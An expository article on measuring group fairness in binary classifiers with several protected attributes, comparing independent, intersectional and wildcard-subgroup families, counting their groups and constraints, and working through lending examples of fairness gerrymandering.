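# Independent, intersectional and wildcard-subgroup fairness in classification with several protected attributes

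## Protected attributes, groups and equal rates

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that assigns people or things to classes. A binary classifier has two classes. A bank might use one to approve or refuse loan applications, and employers, hospitals and courts use classifiers too. A classifier that is accurate overall may still treat one part of the population worse than another. Research on algorithmic fairness tries to define equal treatment numerically. Much of it compares the decisions received by groups that differ in a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, across which the classifier has to treat people alike.

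The groups are obvious when there is one protected attribute, but with two or more there are several defensible ways to choose them. A classifier can pass the equal-rates comparison for one set of groups and fail it for another.

### Equal rates for one attribute

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the data behind a loan classifier as triples. Each past applicant contributes features X (income, payment history, loan size), a protected attribute A (such as race) and a label Y for the loan's outcome. Here, Y = 1 means that the applicant repays, and the classifier's output h = 1 means approval, so 1 is the desirable value of both.

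Even with A deleted from the data, a classifier can still use other features that encode it, such as zip code, which often correlates with race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Group tests therefore measure the classifier's decisions, regardless of how it reaches them.

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the positive prediction. For a group g it is r(g) = P(h = 1 | g), and for the whole population it is r = P(h = 1). The term is used in American employment practice, where under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for loans, and the bank approves 300 of the men and 140 of the women.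 The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so their ratio is 0.7 and the bank would fail a four-fifths test.

Demographic parity, which many papers call "statistical parity", is stricter because it requires equal selection rates. Agarwal and colleagues write it as r(g) = r for every group g, meaning that each group's rate must equal the population's. This is equivalent to requiring the groups' rates to equal one another, because the population rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by size. But comparing with the population takes fewer comparisons (ten for ten groups, instead of forty-five for all possible pairs), and it still makes sense when groups overlap, as they will once there is a second attribute.

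A group's violation, the absolute difference |r(g) − r| between its rate and the population's, measures how far a classifier is from parity. The bank approves 440 of 1,000 applicants, so r is 44%, and the violation is 6 percentage points for men and 9 for women. The violation is smaller for men because there are more of them, which makes the population rate closer to theirs. If two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the population and their rates differ by d, the first has a violation of (1 − p)d and the second a violation of pd. The smaller group therefore always has the larger violation, and a minority of 5% would have a violation of 0.95d.

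In practice, fairness criteria allow some violation. Agarwal and colleagues replace each equality with two inequalities, one limiting how high a group's rate can be and the other how low, and let the user choose the slack in each. On a finite data set, they add a further allowance for sampling error. Often a single tolerance, ν, sets the largest violation allowed for every group. The bank passes at ν = 0.10 but fails at ν = 0.08 because the women's rate is out of bounds, although the men's is within them. Two groups on opposite sides of the population rate can each be within ν of it yet differ by up to 2ν, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points may permit a gap of 10.

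### Which rate to equalise

Demographic parity takes no account of who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, raise two objections to it. First, a bank could satisfy the criterion by choosing creditworthy men carefully and approving women at random, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This could happen without malice if the bank had too little past data on women. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. Suppose 400 of the 600 men and 200 of the 400 women would repay. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, 67% of the men and 50% of the women. To restore parity, it would have to turn away men who would repay or lend to women who would default.

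Their alternative, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. It requires the true-positive rate, P(h = 1 | g, Y = 1), to be the same in every group, so among applicants who would repay, a woman should be as likely as a man to get the loan. A classifier that predicts repayment perfectly meets this requirement, with a rate of 100% for both sexes. If 280 of the real bank's 300 approved men and 120 of its 140 approved women would repay, the true-positive rates are 70% for men and 60% for women, against 66.7% for everyone who would repay. Violation and tolerance are defined as before, and the violations here are 3.3 points for men and 6.7 for women. The gap between the sexes is 10 points, compared with 15 for selection rates, because part of the difference in selection rates came from the difference in repayment.

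Equalized odds is stricter and also requires equal false-positive rates, so that applicants who would default have the same chance of approval in each group. Checking both criteria requires knowing Y, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Selection rates can be calculated from the decisions alone.

Which rate matters depends on the use. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women when a disease is more common in one sex. They add that in European law a disparity in rates does not by itself establish discrimination, nor does parity rule it out. The choice of rate is largely separate from the choice of groups to compare, since any of these rates can be used with any list of groups. Demographic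 parity is the simplest to calculate and is the usual choice for comparing lists of groups.

### Which groups to compare

With a single protected attribute, each value defines one group. If the bank's records have five values for race, there are five groups, and every applicant is in exactly one of them.

Now suppose the bank must treat both race and sex as protected attributes, each with two values for simplicity. The formula r(g) = r does not specify which groups g ranges over. The bank can take A to be sex and compare women with men, then take A to be race and compare Black with white applicants. Or it can take A to be the pair and compare Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Both apply the definition correctly. A Black woman belongs to three groups (women, Black applicants and Black women), but the first procedure never computes the approval rate for Black women. *Doubly-Regressing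 Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a lending example in which approval rates can be equal between men and women while women of a minority race fare much worse.

Written rules outside machine learning also differ in whether they treat protected attributes singly or in combination. The four-fifths rule refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group", which, read literally, takes the attributes one at a time. According to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), Facebook's policy on hate speech covered any group definable by a conjunction of protected attributes, so Black women were a protected class separate from Black people and from women.

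With age as a third attribute, the bank could also ask about older women of any race. That group is narrower than "women" and broader than "older Black women", and neither of the two procedures checks it. To include groups like this, the bank would have to check every group formed by fixing some attributes and leaving the others open.

Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the concern about combinations of attributes to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose 1989 account of intersectionality holds that the discrimination a Black woman faces can differ from what women in general or Black people in general face. Kearns and colleagues brought this concern into the study of classifiers. They used the term "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result, for the failure in which a classifier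 appears fair on each attribute separately but treats some combination badly. Their remedy was to require parity over a very large class of groups at once. They also multiplied each group's violation by the group's share of the population and capped the product at γ, because the rates of very small groups are hard to estimate.

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) is the source of the three-way distinction between groups: those from each attribute separately, those from full combinations, and those from any subset of the attributes. These are common cases, and the paper's theory allows any groups that depend only on the protected attributes. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020) under *Fairness with Overlapping Groups; a Probabilistic Perspective*, one reviewer asked why the paper chose these three families when groups might equally be defined with "or",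 such as women who are over 50 or under 20. The three families don't include that group, so a lender worried about it would have to add it by hand.

The preprint by Yang and colleagues misprints the definition of demographic parity. It writes rates in terms of a confusion matrix, in which C with subscripts k and ℓ is the share of people whose true label is k and whose prediction is ℓ. The selection rate is therefore C₀₁ + C₁₁, approved defaulters plus approved repayers, but the preprint prints C₀₀ + C₁₁, which is the classifier's accuracy. The bank with perfect foresight would pass the misprinted test because it is 100% accurate for both sexes, even though it approves 67% of men and 50% of women. Another reviewer caught the error, and Yang and colleagues acknowledged it as a typo; their experiments used the right quantity. The conference version corrects the subscripts in the displayed formula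 but not in the sentence before it, and a plus sign in the formula should still be a minus.

### The same groups under different names

Terminology varies between papers. "Marginal" is the most common synonym for "one attribute at a time", and both Kim and colleagues and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) use it. The name comes from tables, such as one of race by sex, that show the totals for each race and each sex in the margins. "Subgroup" is more confusing because its meaning varies. Kim and colleagues use it for one full combination of attribute values, and *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) likewise uses "subgroup fairness" for parity across the joint values of all the attributes. Kearns and colleagues use it for any group in a class the user specifies, which may include groups that no list of attribute values describes, such as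 everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), by James Foulds and colleagues, calls the full combinations "bottom-level" groups.

| Kind of group | Example with race, sex and age | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Independent group: one attribute fixed | all women | "independent" (Yang and colleagues); "marginal" (Kim and colleagues) |
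| Cell: every attribute fixed | Black women over 60 | "intersectional" (Yang and colleagues); "subgroup" (Kim and colleagues); "bottom-level" (*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*) |
| Wildcard subgroup: any selection of attributes fixed, the rest open | women over 60, of any race | "gerrymandering" (Yang and colleagues); "second-order marginal" when two attributes are fixed (Kim and colleagues) |
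| Any group in a specified class | everyone above a threshold on a weighted sum of attributes | "subgroup" (Kearns and colleagues) |

Yang and colleagues define a "gerrymandering group" by a restriction a_I = s, where I is a subset of the attributes and the group contains everyone whose values on I are s. The name is unfortunate because these groups are used to address gerrymandering. A wildcard pattern such as (woman, *, over 60) expresses the same thing, with the asterisk matching any race. Independent groups and cells are both special cases. Gohar and Cheng describe gerrymandering groups as the union of the independent and intersectional groups, which is adequate for two attributes but with three leaves out groups such as women over 60.

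Two more terms related to rates have conflicting meanings. Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for equal false-positive rates, while Hardt and colleagues use it for equal true-positive rates. In the loan example, the false-positive rate concerns applicants who would default, and the true-positive rate concerns applicants who would repay. Grazioso and colleagues, following a classification by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, use "independence" for demographic parity, which requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. This criterion can be imposed on cells as well as on independent groups.

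## The three families of groups and how many each contains

Suppose each person has M protected attributes, all binary for now. A person's protected values form a string of M binary digits. If the bank codes sex, race and age so that 1 means woman, Black and over 60 respectively, a white woman over 60 is `101`.

A pattern is a string of the same length with 0, 1 or an asterisk in each position. A person matches the pattern if their digits agree with it wherever it has a digit. An asterisk matches either value. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) uses this notation, with X for the asterisk, to find kinds of people missing from a dataset. Its pattern X1X0 matches 1100 and 0110, but not 1010, which has a 0 in the second position. The order of a pattern is the number of positions that hold a digit.

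Each family of groups is a set of patterns:

- The independent groups are the patterns of order 1, which have one digit and M − 1 asterisks.
- The cells are the patterns of order M, which have no asterisks.
- The wildcard subgroups are all the patterns in `{0,1,*}^M`, whatever their order.

### Every group for two and three attributes

With two attributes, the independent groups are `0*`, `1*`, `*0` and `*1`, and the cells are `00`, `01`, `10` and `11`. The wildcard family consists of these eight patterns and `**`, which matches everybody.

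The whole population's selection rate is r by definition, so `**` always satisfies parity. When M = 2, the wildcard criterion therefore requires only parity for the independent groups and the cells. Many examples in this literature use only race and sex, so they can't show what the wildcard criterion adds to those two requirements.

The difference appears with a third attribute:

| Order | Patterns for sex, race and age | Number |
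|---|---|---|
| 0 (whole population) | `***` | 1 |
| 1 (independent groups) | `0**` `1**` `*0*` `*1*` `**0` `**1` | 6 |
| 2 (pairwise groups) | `00*` `01*` `10*` `11*` `0*0` `0*1` `1*0` `1*1` `*00` `*01` `*10` `*11` | 12 |
| 3 (cells) | `000` `001` `010` `011` `100` `101` `110` `111` | 8 |

The 12 pairwise groups are neither independent groups nor cells. One of them is `1*1`, women over 60 of either race.

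### Deriving the counts

With M binary protected attributes, an independent group is defined by one attribute and one of its two values, so there are 2M of them. A cell specifies one of two values for every attribute, so there are 2^M cells. A wildcard subgroup has three options for each attribute, either value or a wildcard, so there are 3^M.

In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) derive 3^M by combining logical conditions. They treat "is a woman" and "is not a woman" as two separate conditions, and define a subgroup by any set of such conditions joined with "and". M attributes give 2M conditions, which have 4^M subsets, but a subset that contains both a condition and its negation describes nobody. Excluding those subsets leaves three possibilities for each attribute: the condition, its negation, or neither.

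Counting the patterns by order gives the same total. A pattern of order j fixes j of the M positions, which can be chosen in C(M, j) ways, and each fixed position has two possible values, so there are C(M, j) × 2^j patterns of order j. By the binomial theorem, summing over j from 0 to M gives (2 + 1)^M = 3^M.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* counts (K + 1)^p − 1 groups for p attributes with K values each, or 26 groups for three binary attributes instead of 27. It sums C(p, j) × K^j from j = 1 to p, where j is the number of attributes that define a group. Starting at j = 1 leaves out the whole population, which needs no protection. Yang and colleagues include the whole population in their count of 3^M for M binary attributes. Their definition fixes a subset I of the attributes, and the count is correct only if I can be anything from no attributes to all of them.

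A footnote by Kearns and colleagues on Facebook's hate-speech policy gives a third figure, 2^d groups for d attributes. This is right if each attribute contributes a single protected property, such as "Black" or "woman", which a group either includes or omits. If both values of every attribute can define a group, the number is 3^d. The policy lists eight attributes, so even if all were binary, the two readings would give 256 and 6,561 groups.

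| M | Independent groups (2M) | Cells (2^M) | Wildcard subgroups (3^M) | Wildcard subgroups of orders 2 to M − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 | 200 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 58,004 |
| 18 | 36 | 262,144 | 387,420,489 | 387,158,308 |

The last column counts the groups that only the wildcard family contains, apart from the whole population. At M = 10 they already make up 98% of the family. The last row is realistic, since Kim and colleagues use 18 protected attributes with the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes American communities. Two of the three options at each position are digits, so the average wildcard pattern fixes two thirds of the attributes, or 12 out of 18, and most groups in the family are quite specific.

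These are counts of patterns, and two patterns can match the same people. If everyone over 60 in the bank's records happens to be white, `**1` and `*01` are the same group. Some patterns match nobody, either by chance or because the combination is almost impossible, such as teenagers with graduate degrees, an example from Asudeh and colleagues. The formulas give the number of distinct non-empty groups when every cell contains at least one person.

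### Attributes with more than two values

Let attribute m have Kₘ values. The derivations carry over with Kₘ in place of 2:

- independent groups: K₁ + K₂ + … + K_M
- cells: K₁ × K₂ × … × K_M
- wildcard subgroups: (K₁ + 1) × (K₂ + 1) × … × (K_M + 1)

The extra 1 in each factor of the last product is the asterisk.

Kim and colleagues also use CivilComments, a set of comments labelled as toxic or not. It has three protected attributes, which are sex (male, female, other), race (Black, white, Asian, other) and religion (Christian, other). There are 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 independent groups, 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cells and 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 wildcard subgroups. The 60 are the whole population, the 9 independent groups, 26 pairwise groups (12 for sex and race, 6 for sex and religion, 8 for race and religion) and the 24 cells.

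Database designers came across the same product long before fairness researchers did. *Data Cube* proposes a database operation that computes totals for every selection of columns at once, using the word ALL where a pattern has an asterisk. Its example is a table of car sales with 2 models, 3 years and 3 colours, which has 18 full combinations and 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 rows including subtotals.

The wildcard family is larger than the set of cells by a factor of (1 + 1/K₁) × … × (1 + 1/K_M). For binary attributes, the factor is 1.5^M, which is nearly 1,500 at M = 18. For four attributes with four values each, it is only 2.4. According to *Data Cube*, the subtotals should add little in databases whose columns have tens or hundreds of values. So the large gap between 2^M and 3^M comes from having many attributes with few values each.

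Researchers often make attributes binary to simplify the mathematics, but this can change which groups the family contains. Němeček and colleagues suggest one-hot encoding, which replaces race with a separate yes/no column for each race. With four races, a pattern can then select everyone who is not Asian, a union of three races that the original attribute does not define as a group. The patterns on the four new columns select 15 non-empty groups, one for every non-empty set of races, whereas the original attribute gives five (the four races and everybody). Treating sex and religion the same way increases the number of wildcard subgroups in CivilComments from 60 to 7 × 15 × 3 = 315.

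A more compact encoding has a similar effect. *Accurate and Efficient Private Release of Datacubes and Contingency Tables* (2012), a paper on publishing tables of counts without exposing individuals, numbers an attribute's values in binary, so that four races need only two columns. Four of the nine patterns on those columns are pairs of races that share a binary digit, and which races are paired depends on the numbering. This is harmless for publishing tables, but a fairness audit should define its patterns on the original attributes.

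### How the families fit together

The wildcard family contains every independent group and every cell, because it contains patterns of every order. Neither of the smaller families contains the other when M is at least 2. Each independent group is a union of 2^(M−1) cells, and each cell is the intersection of M independent groups. For example, the cell `101` is the intersection of `1**`, `*0*` and `**1`.

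Yang and colleagues describe the wildcard family as the closure of the independent groups under intersection. To build it, one starts with the independent groups and keeps adding overlaps until no new groups appear. A pattern of order k is the overlap of k independent groups, one for each position it fixes. Two patterns overlap in another pattern, as `1**` and `**1` do in `1*1`, unless they disagree at a position, as `1**` and `0**` do, in which case nobody belongs to both. Strictly speaking, the closure therefore includes the empty group, which has no selection rate and which the 3^M count leaves out. It also includes the whole population, as the overlap of no groups.

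Some papers use "intersectional" loosely. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* defines intersectional fairness as considering "all intersections of marginal groups", which, taken literally, is the wildcard family. Yang and colleagues call the cells "intersectional groups", but their full name for the wildcard subgroups is "gerrymandering intersectional groups".

A person belongs to M independent groups, one for each attribute, and to exactly one cell. To list the person's wildcard subgroups, start with their own string of digits and either keep each digit or replace it with an asterisk. There are two choices at each position and so 2^M subgroups. A Black woman over 60 belongs to eight:

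- everybody (`***`)
- women, Black applicants and people over 60 (`1**`, `*1*`, `**1`)
- Black women, women over 60 and Black people over 60 (`11*`, `1*1`, `*11`)
- Black women over 60 (`111`)

The number stays at 2^M however many values each attribute has, because the person has only one value of each. For the same reason, the simplest algorithm in *Data Cube* updates 2^N totals for every new record with N columns.

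The average size of a group is the total number of memberships divided by the number of groups. Each person matches 2^M of the 3^M patterns, so the average wildcard subgroup contains (2/3)^M of the population. With ten attributes and 1,000 applicants, the average is about 17 people per wildcard subgroup, one per intersectional cell and 500 per independent group.

### Fewer equations than groups

Each group g in a family gives one parity condition, r(g) = r, but many of these conditions follow from others. A group's surplus is its actual approvals minus the approvals it would have had at the population's rate, so parity holds for a group exactly when its surplus is zero. The bank that approved 140 of 400 women and 300 of 600 men had an overall rate of 44%. At that rate it would have approved 176 women and 264 men, so the women's surplus is −36 and the men's is 36. These two surpluses always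 cancel because the surplus of the whole population is zero. If one is zero, the other must be too, so the two parity conditions amount to one equation.

Surpluses add up across groups that do not overlap. For example, the surplus of `1**` is the surplus of `1*0` plus that of `1*1`. We can use this rule to count the equations left in each family after removing those that follow from others.

**Independent groups.** Each binary attribute divides the population into two groups and gives one equation, for a total of M. None of these equations follows from the rest. If a classifier satisfies all M and we move one approval from a woman to a man of the same race and age group, the surpluses by race and age stay at zero, but the surpluses by sex do not. This argument requires the data to contain two people who differ only in the attribute being tested, which is impossible if that attribute is redundant.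 If the bank recorded age twice, as "over 60" and as "born more than 60 years ago", no two people would differ in only one of those columns, and both would give the same equation.

**Cells.** The 2^M surpluses can take any values that add up to zero. If all but one are zero, the last must be zero too, so there are 2^M − 1 equations.

**Wildcard subgroups.** Every wildcard subgroup is a union of cells, so if all the cells have a surplus of zero, every wildcard subgroup does too. The cells also belong to this family, so the number of equations is again 2^M − 1.

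At M = 18, the 36 independent groups impose 18 equations, the 262,144 cells impose 262,143, and the 387 million wildcard subgroups impose the same 262,143. When attributes have more than two values, the independent groups impose (K₁ − 1) + … + (K_M − 1) equations, and the other two families each impose one fewer than the number of cells. For CivilComments, the three families impose 6, 23 and 23 equations. Most cells may be empty in a real dataset, and an empty cell has no rate to equalise, so the intersectional and wildcard families each impose one fewer equation than the number of occupied cells.

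Some papers compare each group with everyone outside it instead of with the whole population. One is *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which develops a fairness measure that allows for sampling noise. Exact parity is the same condition under both comparisons, because the population's rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the group. Comparing each group with everyone outside it also makes the redundancy easier to see, because when there are two sexes, comparing women with everyone else is the same as comparing men with everyone else. The all-wildcard pattern has to be left out because nobody is outside it.

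The same numbers apply to equal opportunity if we count only people with Y = 1. Equalized odds doubles them because it equalises two rates. This all assumes exact parity. With a tolerance, a condition that is redundant under exact parity may no longer be redundant. For example, at ν = 0.08 the bank's men were within bounds and its women were not.

### Stopping at a chosen order

The families that contain every pattern up to some order k lie between the independent groups and the full wildcard family. Kim and colleagues define a fairness measure for each order. First-order marginal fairness concerns the independent groups, and second-order marginal fairness the pairwise groups. Asudeh and colleagues use a similar cut-off to describe datasets. Their "maximum covered level" is the highest order up to which every pattern that matters has enough records.

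Excluding the whole population, the number of groups up to order k is the sum of C(M, j) × 2^j from j = 1 to k. The number of equations is smaller, at C(M, 1) + C(M, 2) + … + C(M, k), because each set of attributes adds only one new equation. For example, if the surpluses of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants are all zero and Black women have a surplus of t, then Black men must have −t, white women −t and white men t. The single equation t = 0 therefore makes all four pairwise surpluses zero. Likewise, once the pairwise surpluses for three attributes are zero, one number determines all eight surpluses for the triple.

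*Private sampling* (2021), another paper on protecting privacy in published data, gives the general version of this argument. It codes binary values as −1 and 1 and defines a Walsh function for each set of attributes as the product of their codes. Any quantity defined on the cells, such as the surplus, is a weighted sum of these functions. The weights on the functions with at most k attributes determine the totals for every pattern up to order k. There are C(M, j) functions with j attributes. The function with no attributes corresponds to the whole population and adds no equation.

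For 18 binary attributes the numbers are:

| Highest order included | Groups, without the whole population | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 648 | 171 |
| 3 | 7,176 | 987 |
| 4 | 56,136 | 4,047 |
| 18 | 387,420,488 | 262,143 |

A family with no groups of order M always imposes fewer linearly independent equations than the cells do, even if it has more groups. With three attributes, the 18 groups of orders 1 and 2 give six such equations, while the eight cells give seven.

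### The outer limit

Kim and colleagues allow any set of cells to count as a group, including sets that no wildcard pattern can describe. Each of the 2^M cells is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^(2^M) possible groups, including the empty one and the whole population. With two attributes there are 16: the nine wildcard subgroups, the empty group, four unions of three cells, and two "diagonal" pairs (Black women with white men, and Black men with white women). With three attributes there are 256 groups, and with 18 the number of groups has 78,914 digits.

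Exact parity for all of these groups still takes only 2^M − 1 equations, because each group is a union of cells. No family defined by the protected attributes alone can require more. This limit doesn't apply to groups that depend on something else, but a criterion can't include all such groups. Kearns and colleagues explain that any classifier that makes mistakes would then be unfair to the group of people it misclassified.

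## What independent-group fairness guarantees and what it leaves open

A classifier satisfies independent-group fairness when r(g) = r for each of the 2M independent groups. If the bank approves 44% of all applicants, it must also approve 44% of women, 44% of men, 44% of Black applicants and so on. Knowing only one of an applicant's protected attributes then does not help predict the decision.

Independent-group fairness also guarantees parity for some groups that aren't listed. For example, non-Asian people as a group have the population's rate, because the group is made up of several non-overlapping racial groups that each have it. The guarantee doesn't generally extend to groups that combine values of different attributes, such as "women or people over 60". That group's surplus is the surplus of women plus the surplus of people over 60, minus the surplus of women over 60, whom the sum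 counts twice. The first two are zero, so the combined group has parity only if women over 60 do, which independent-group fairness doesn't guarantee.

If a classifier fails the test, at least one cell's rate must also differ from the population's. We can infer much less about the cells from a pass.

### Equal totals, unequal cells

Kearns and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the total. Their classifier gives the positive prediction only to Black men and white women.

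| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every independent group has a selection rate of 50%, and every cell has a violation of 50 percentage points, the largest possible when the population's rate is 50%. Equal opportunity can fail in the same way. If repayment is a coin toss unrelated to race or sex, the true-positive rates equal the selection rates in the table.

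This happens because group measures average over each group's members. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) explains that some members of a disadvantaged group can receive poor scores as long as others in the group score high enough to compensate. Here, white women's higher scores offset Black women's lower scores in the average for women, and Black men's higher scores offset them in the average for Black applicants.

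Discrimination against a combination of attributes also occurs in real cases. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) cites the employment case *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which the discrimination concerned race and gender together. It is less clear how often trained classifiers with good marginal rates have this problem. Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data, but later papers give different accounts of their 2019 follow-up study. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods frequently met marginal constraints while showing substantial violations at intersections. According to Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, marginal and intersectional unfairness were uncorrelated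 in some cases, correlated in others and sometimes equal, in a setting that weighted violations by group size. On that second account, marginal rates are sometimes a good guide to intersectional unfairness, but an auditor who sees only those rates cannot tell when.

### Refusing a small minority

The table above has violations in every cell, and anyone who looked at a few individual decisions would notice them. When one cell is small, the problem is much easier to miss. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan. A₁ = 1 means that an applicant has a disability and A₂ = 1 that the applicant belongs to a religious minority. Each is true of 100 applicants, and both are true of 10. The bank approves:

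| | A₂ = 1 | A₂ = 0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = 1 | 0 of 10 | 50 of 90 | 50 of 100 |
| A₁ = 0 | 50 of 90 | 400 of 810 | 450 of 900 |
| All | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 500 of 1,000 |

All four independent groups have an approval rate of exactly 50%, yet the bank refuses all ten applicants in the cell `11`. The rates in the other three cells are close to 50%, at 55.6%, 55.6% and 49.4%.

Very few decisions are enough to produce this result. At a 50% approval rate, the ten would have received five approvals, but they received none, so their surplus is −5. Under marginal parity, the four cells' surpluses are equal in size and alternate in sign, so the other three are 5, 5 and −5. A cell's violation is its surplus divided by its number of members. Five approvals are 50 percentage points in a cell of ten, 5.6 points in a cell of 90 and 0.6 points in a cell of 810. Because the surpluses are equal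 in size, the smallest cell always has the largest violation.

With two binary attributes, a bank that approves no more than half of its applicants can always refuse everyone in the smallest cell and keep marginal parity, apart from rounding. For every approval the smallest cell would have received at the population's rate, the bank adds one to each of the two neighbouring cells, which differ from it in one attribute, and removes one from the opposite cell. The neighbouring cells have room for the extra approvals because they are at least as large as the smallest cell and, at the population's rate, have at least as many refusals as approvals. The opposite cell is also at least as large, so it has enough approvals to lose. This can also be possible at higher approval rates. In the population above, the bank could refuse all ten at any overall rate up to 90%.

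### What stays free

Independent-group fairness imposes only M equations on the 2^M cell rates, so one can choose 2^M − M of them and work out the rest, as long as all stay between 0 and 1. For two attributes, the two free numbers are the overall rate and the size of the alternating surplus. There are five free numbers for three attributes, 1,014 for ten, and 262,126 for 18. Parity in every cell would leave only one, the overall rate.

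When the attributes are independent and each value is equally likely, all cells have the same size, and the Walsh functions from the previous section show what the free numbers are. For three attributes, with values coded as x = 1 or x = −1, they give

rate = r + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₁₂x₁x₂ + c₁₃x₁x₃ + c₂₃x₂x₃ + c₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

The coefficient c₁ is the first attribute's own effect, and those with two or three subscripts are interactions, the effects of a combination beyond what its parts contribute separately. Averaging over all cells with x₁ = 1 cancels every term except r and c₁, because each remaining product is 1 in half of those cells and −1 in the other half. If x₁ = 1 means woman, the women's rate is r + c₁ and the men's is r − c₁. Independent-group fairness therefore requires c₁, c₂ and c₃ to be zero but does not restrict the interactions. In the classifier of Kearns and colleagues,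 the only nonzero coefficient is an interaction. With x₁ = 1 for women and x₂ = 1 for Black people, the classifier's rate is 0.5 − 0.5x₁x₂.

If the cells differ in size, this description holds for the surpluses but not for the rates. Among the 1,000 loan applicants, the unweighted average of the two cell rates with A₁ = 1 is 27.8%, compared with 52.5% for A₁ = 0. Disability therefore has an effect of its own if every cell counts equally. This effect does not appear in the marginal rates because they weight each cell by its number of people.

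As the number of attributes grows, near-parity on the independent groups can also arise by chance. Molina and Loiseau generated random joint distributions of ten binary attributes and a prediction. Each marginal rate was an average over 512 cells, so all the marginal rates were close to one half however much the individual cells varied.

### An accurate classifier that gerrymanders

Kearns and colleagues' example is contrived, because nobody would build its classifier to make good predictions. Yang and colleagues give a less contrived example, in which the classifier is designed only for accuracy and the criterion itself leads to the unequal treatment of the cells.

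In a lending example, half of a bank's applicants would repay. Three protected attributes are independent of one another, and each equals 1 for half of the applicants. Among applicants who would repay, each attribute equals 1 for 60%, and the three are again independent. By Bayes' rule, each attribute equal to 1 multiplies the probability of repayment by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each equal to 0 multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. An applicant with all three attributes equal to 1 would repay with probability 0.5 × 1.2³ = 0.864. The probability is 0.576 with two attributes equal to 1, 0.384 with one and 0.256 with none.

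Yang and colleagues define error as the average of |p − q| over the eight cells, where p is the share of a cell that would repay and q is the share the bank approves. Within a cell, the bank must make at least |p − q| mistakes per applicant, by refusing people who would repay or approving people who would default. The measure assumes perfect foresight, so an unconstrained bank would approve exactly the people who would repay and have an error of zero. All the error in the example therefore comes from the fairness constraint.

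| | Perfect foresight, no constraint | Independently fair, two cells changed | Independently fair, one cell changed | Intersectionally fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in cell `111` | 0.864 | 0.464 | 0.064 | 0.384 |
| Rate in the three cells with two 1s | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.384 |
| Rate in the three cells with one 1 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Rate in cell `000` | 0.256 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.384 |
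| Population rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.384 |
| Error | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.148 |
| Largest violation, order 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest violation, order 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Largest violation, order 3 | 0.364 | 0.156 | 0.336 | 0 |

The second column of rates shows Yang and colleagues' solution for independent-group fairness. Its violations grow with the number of attributes that define a group, from 0 for the independent groups to 0.02 for the pairwise groups and 0.156 for the cells. An auditor who checked every pair of attributes would find a gap of only two percentage points and might not go on to check the cells. The cell least likely to repay, `000`, has the highest approval rate.

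With perfect foresight, the bank approves 60% of the people with a given attribute and 40% of those without it, so it has to close a 20-point gap for each of the three attributes. Lowering the rate in `111` or raising it in `000` narrows all three gaps at once. Changing the rate in a mixed cell is less efficient. For example, lowering it in `110` narrows the first two gaps but widens the third. The smallest repair therefore changes only `111` and `000`. Each group consists of four cells, so a one-point change in either of these cells closes a quarter of a point of each gap, and the repair takes 80 points in total. Averaged over the eight cells, this is an error of 10%, the lowest any independently fair classifier can achieve.

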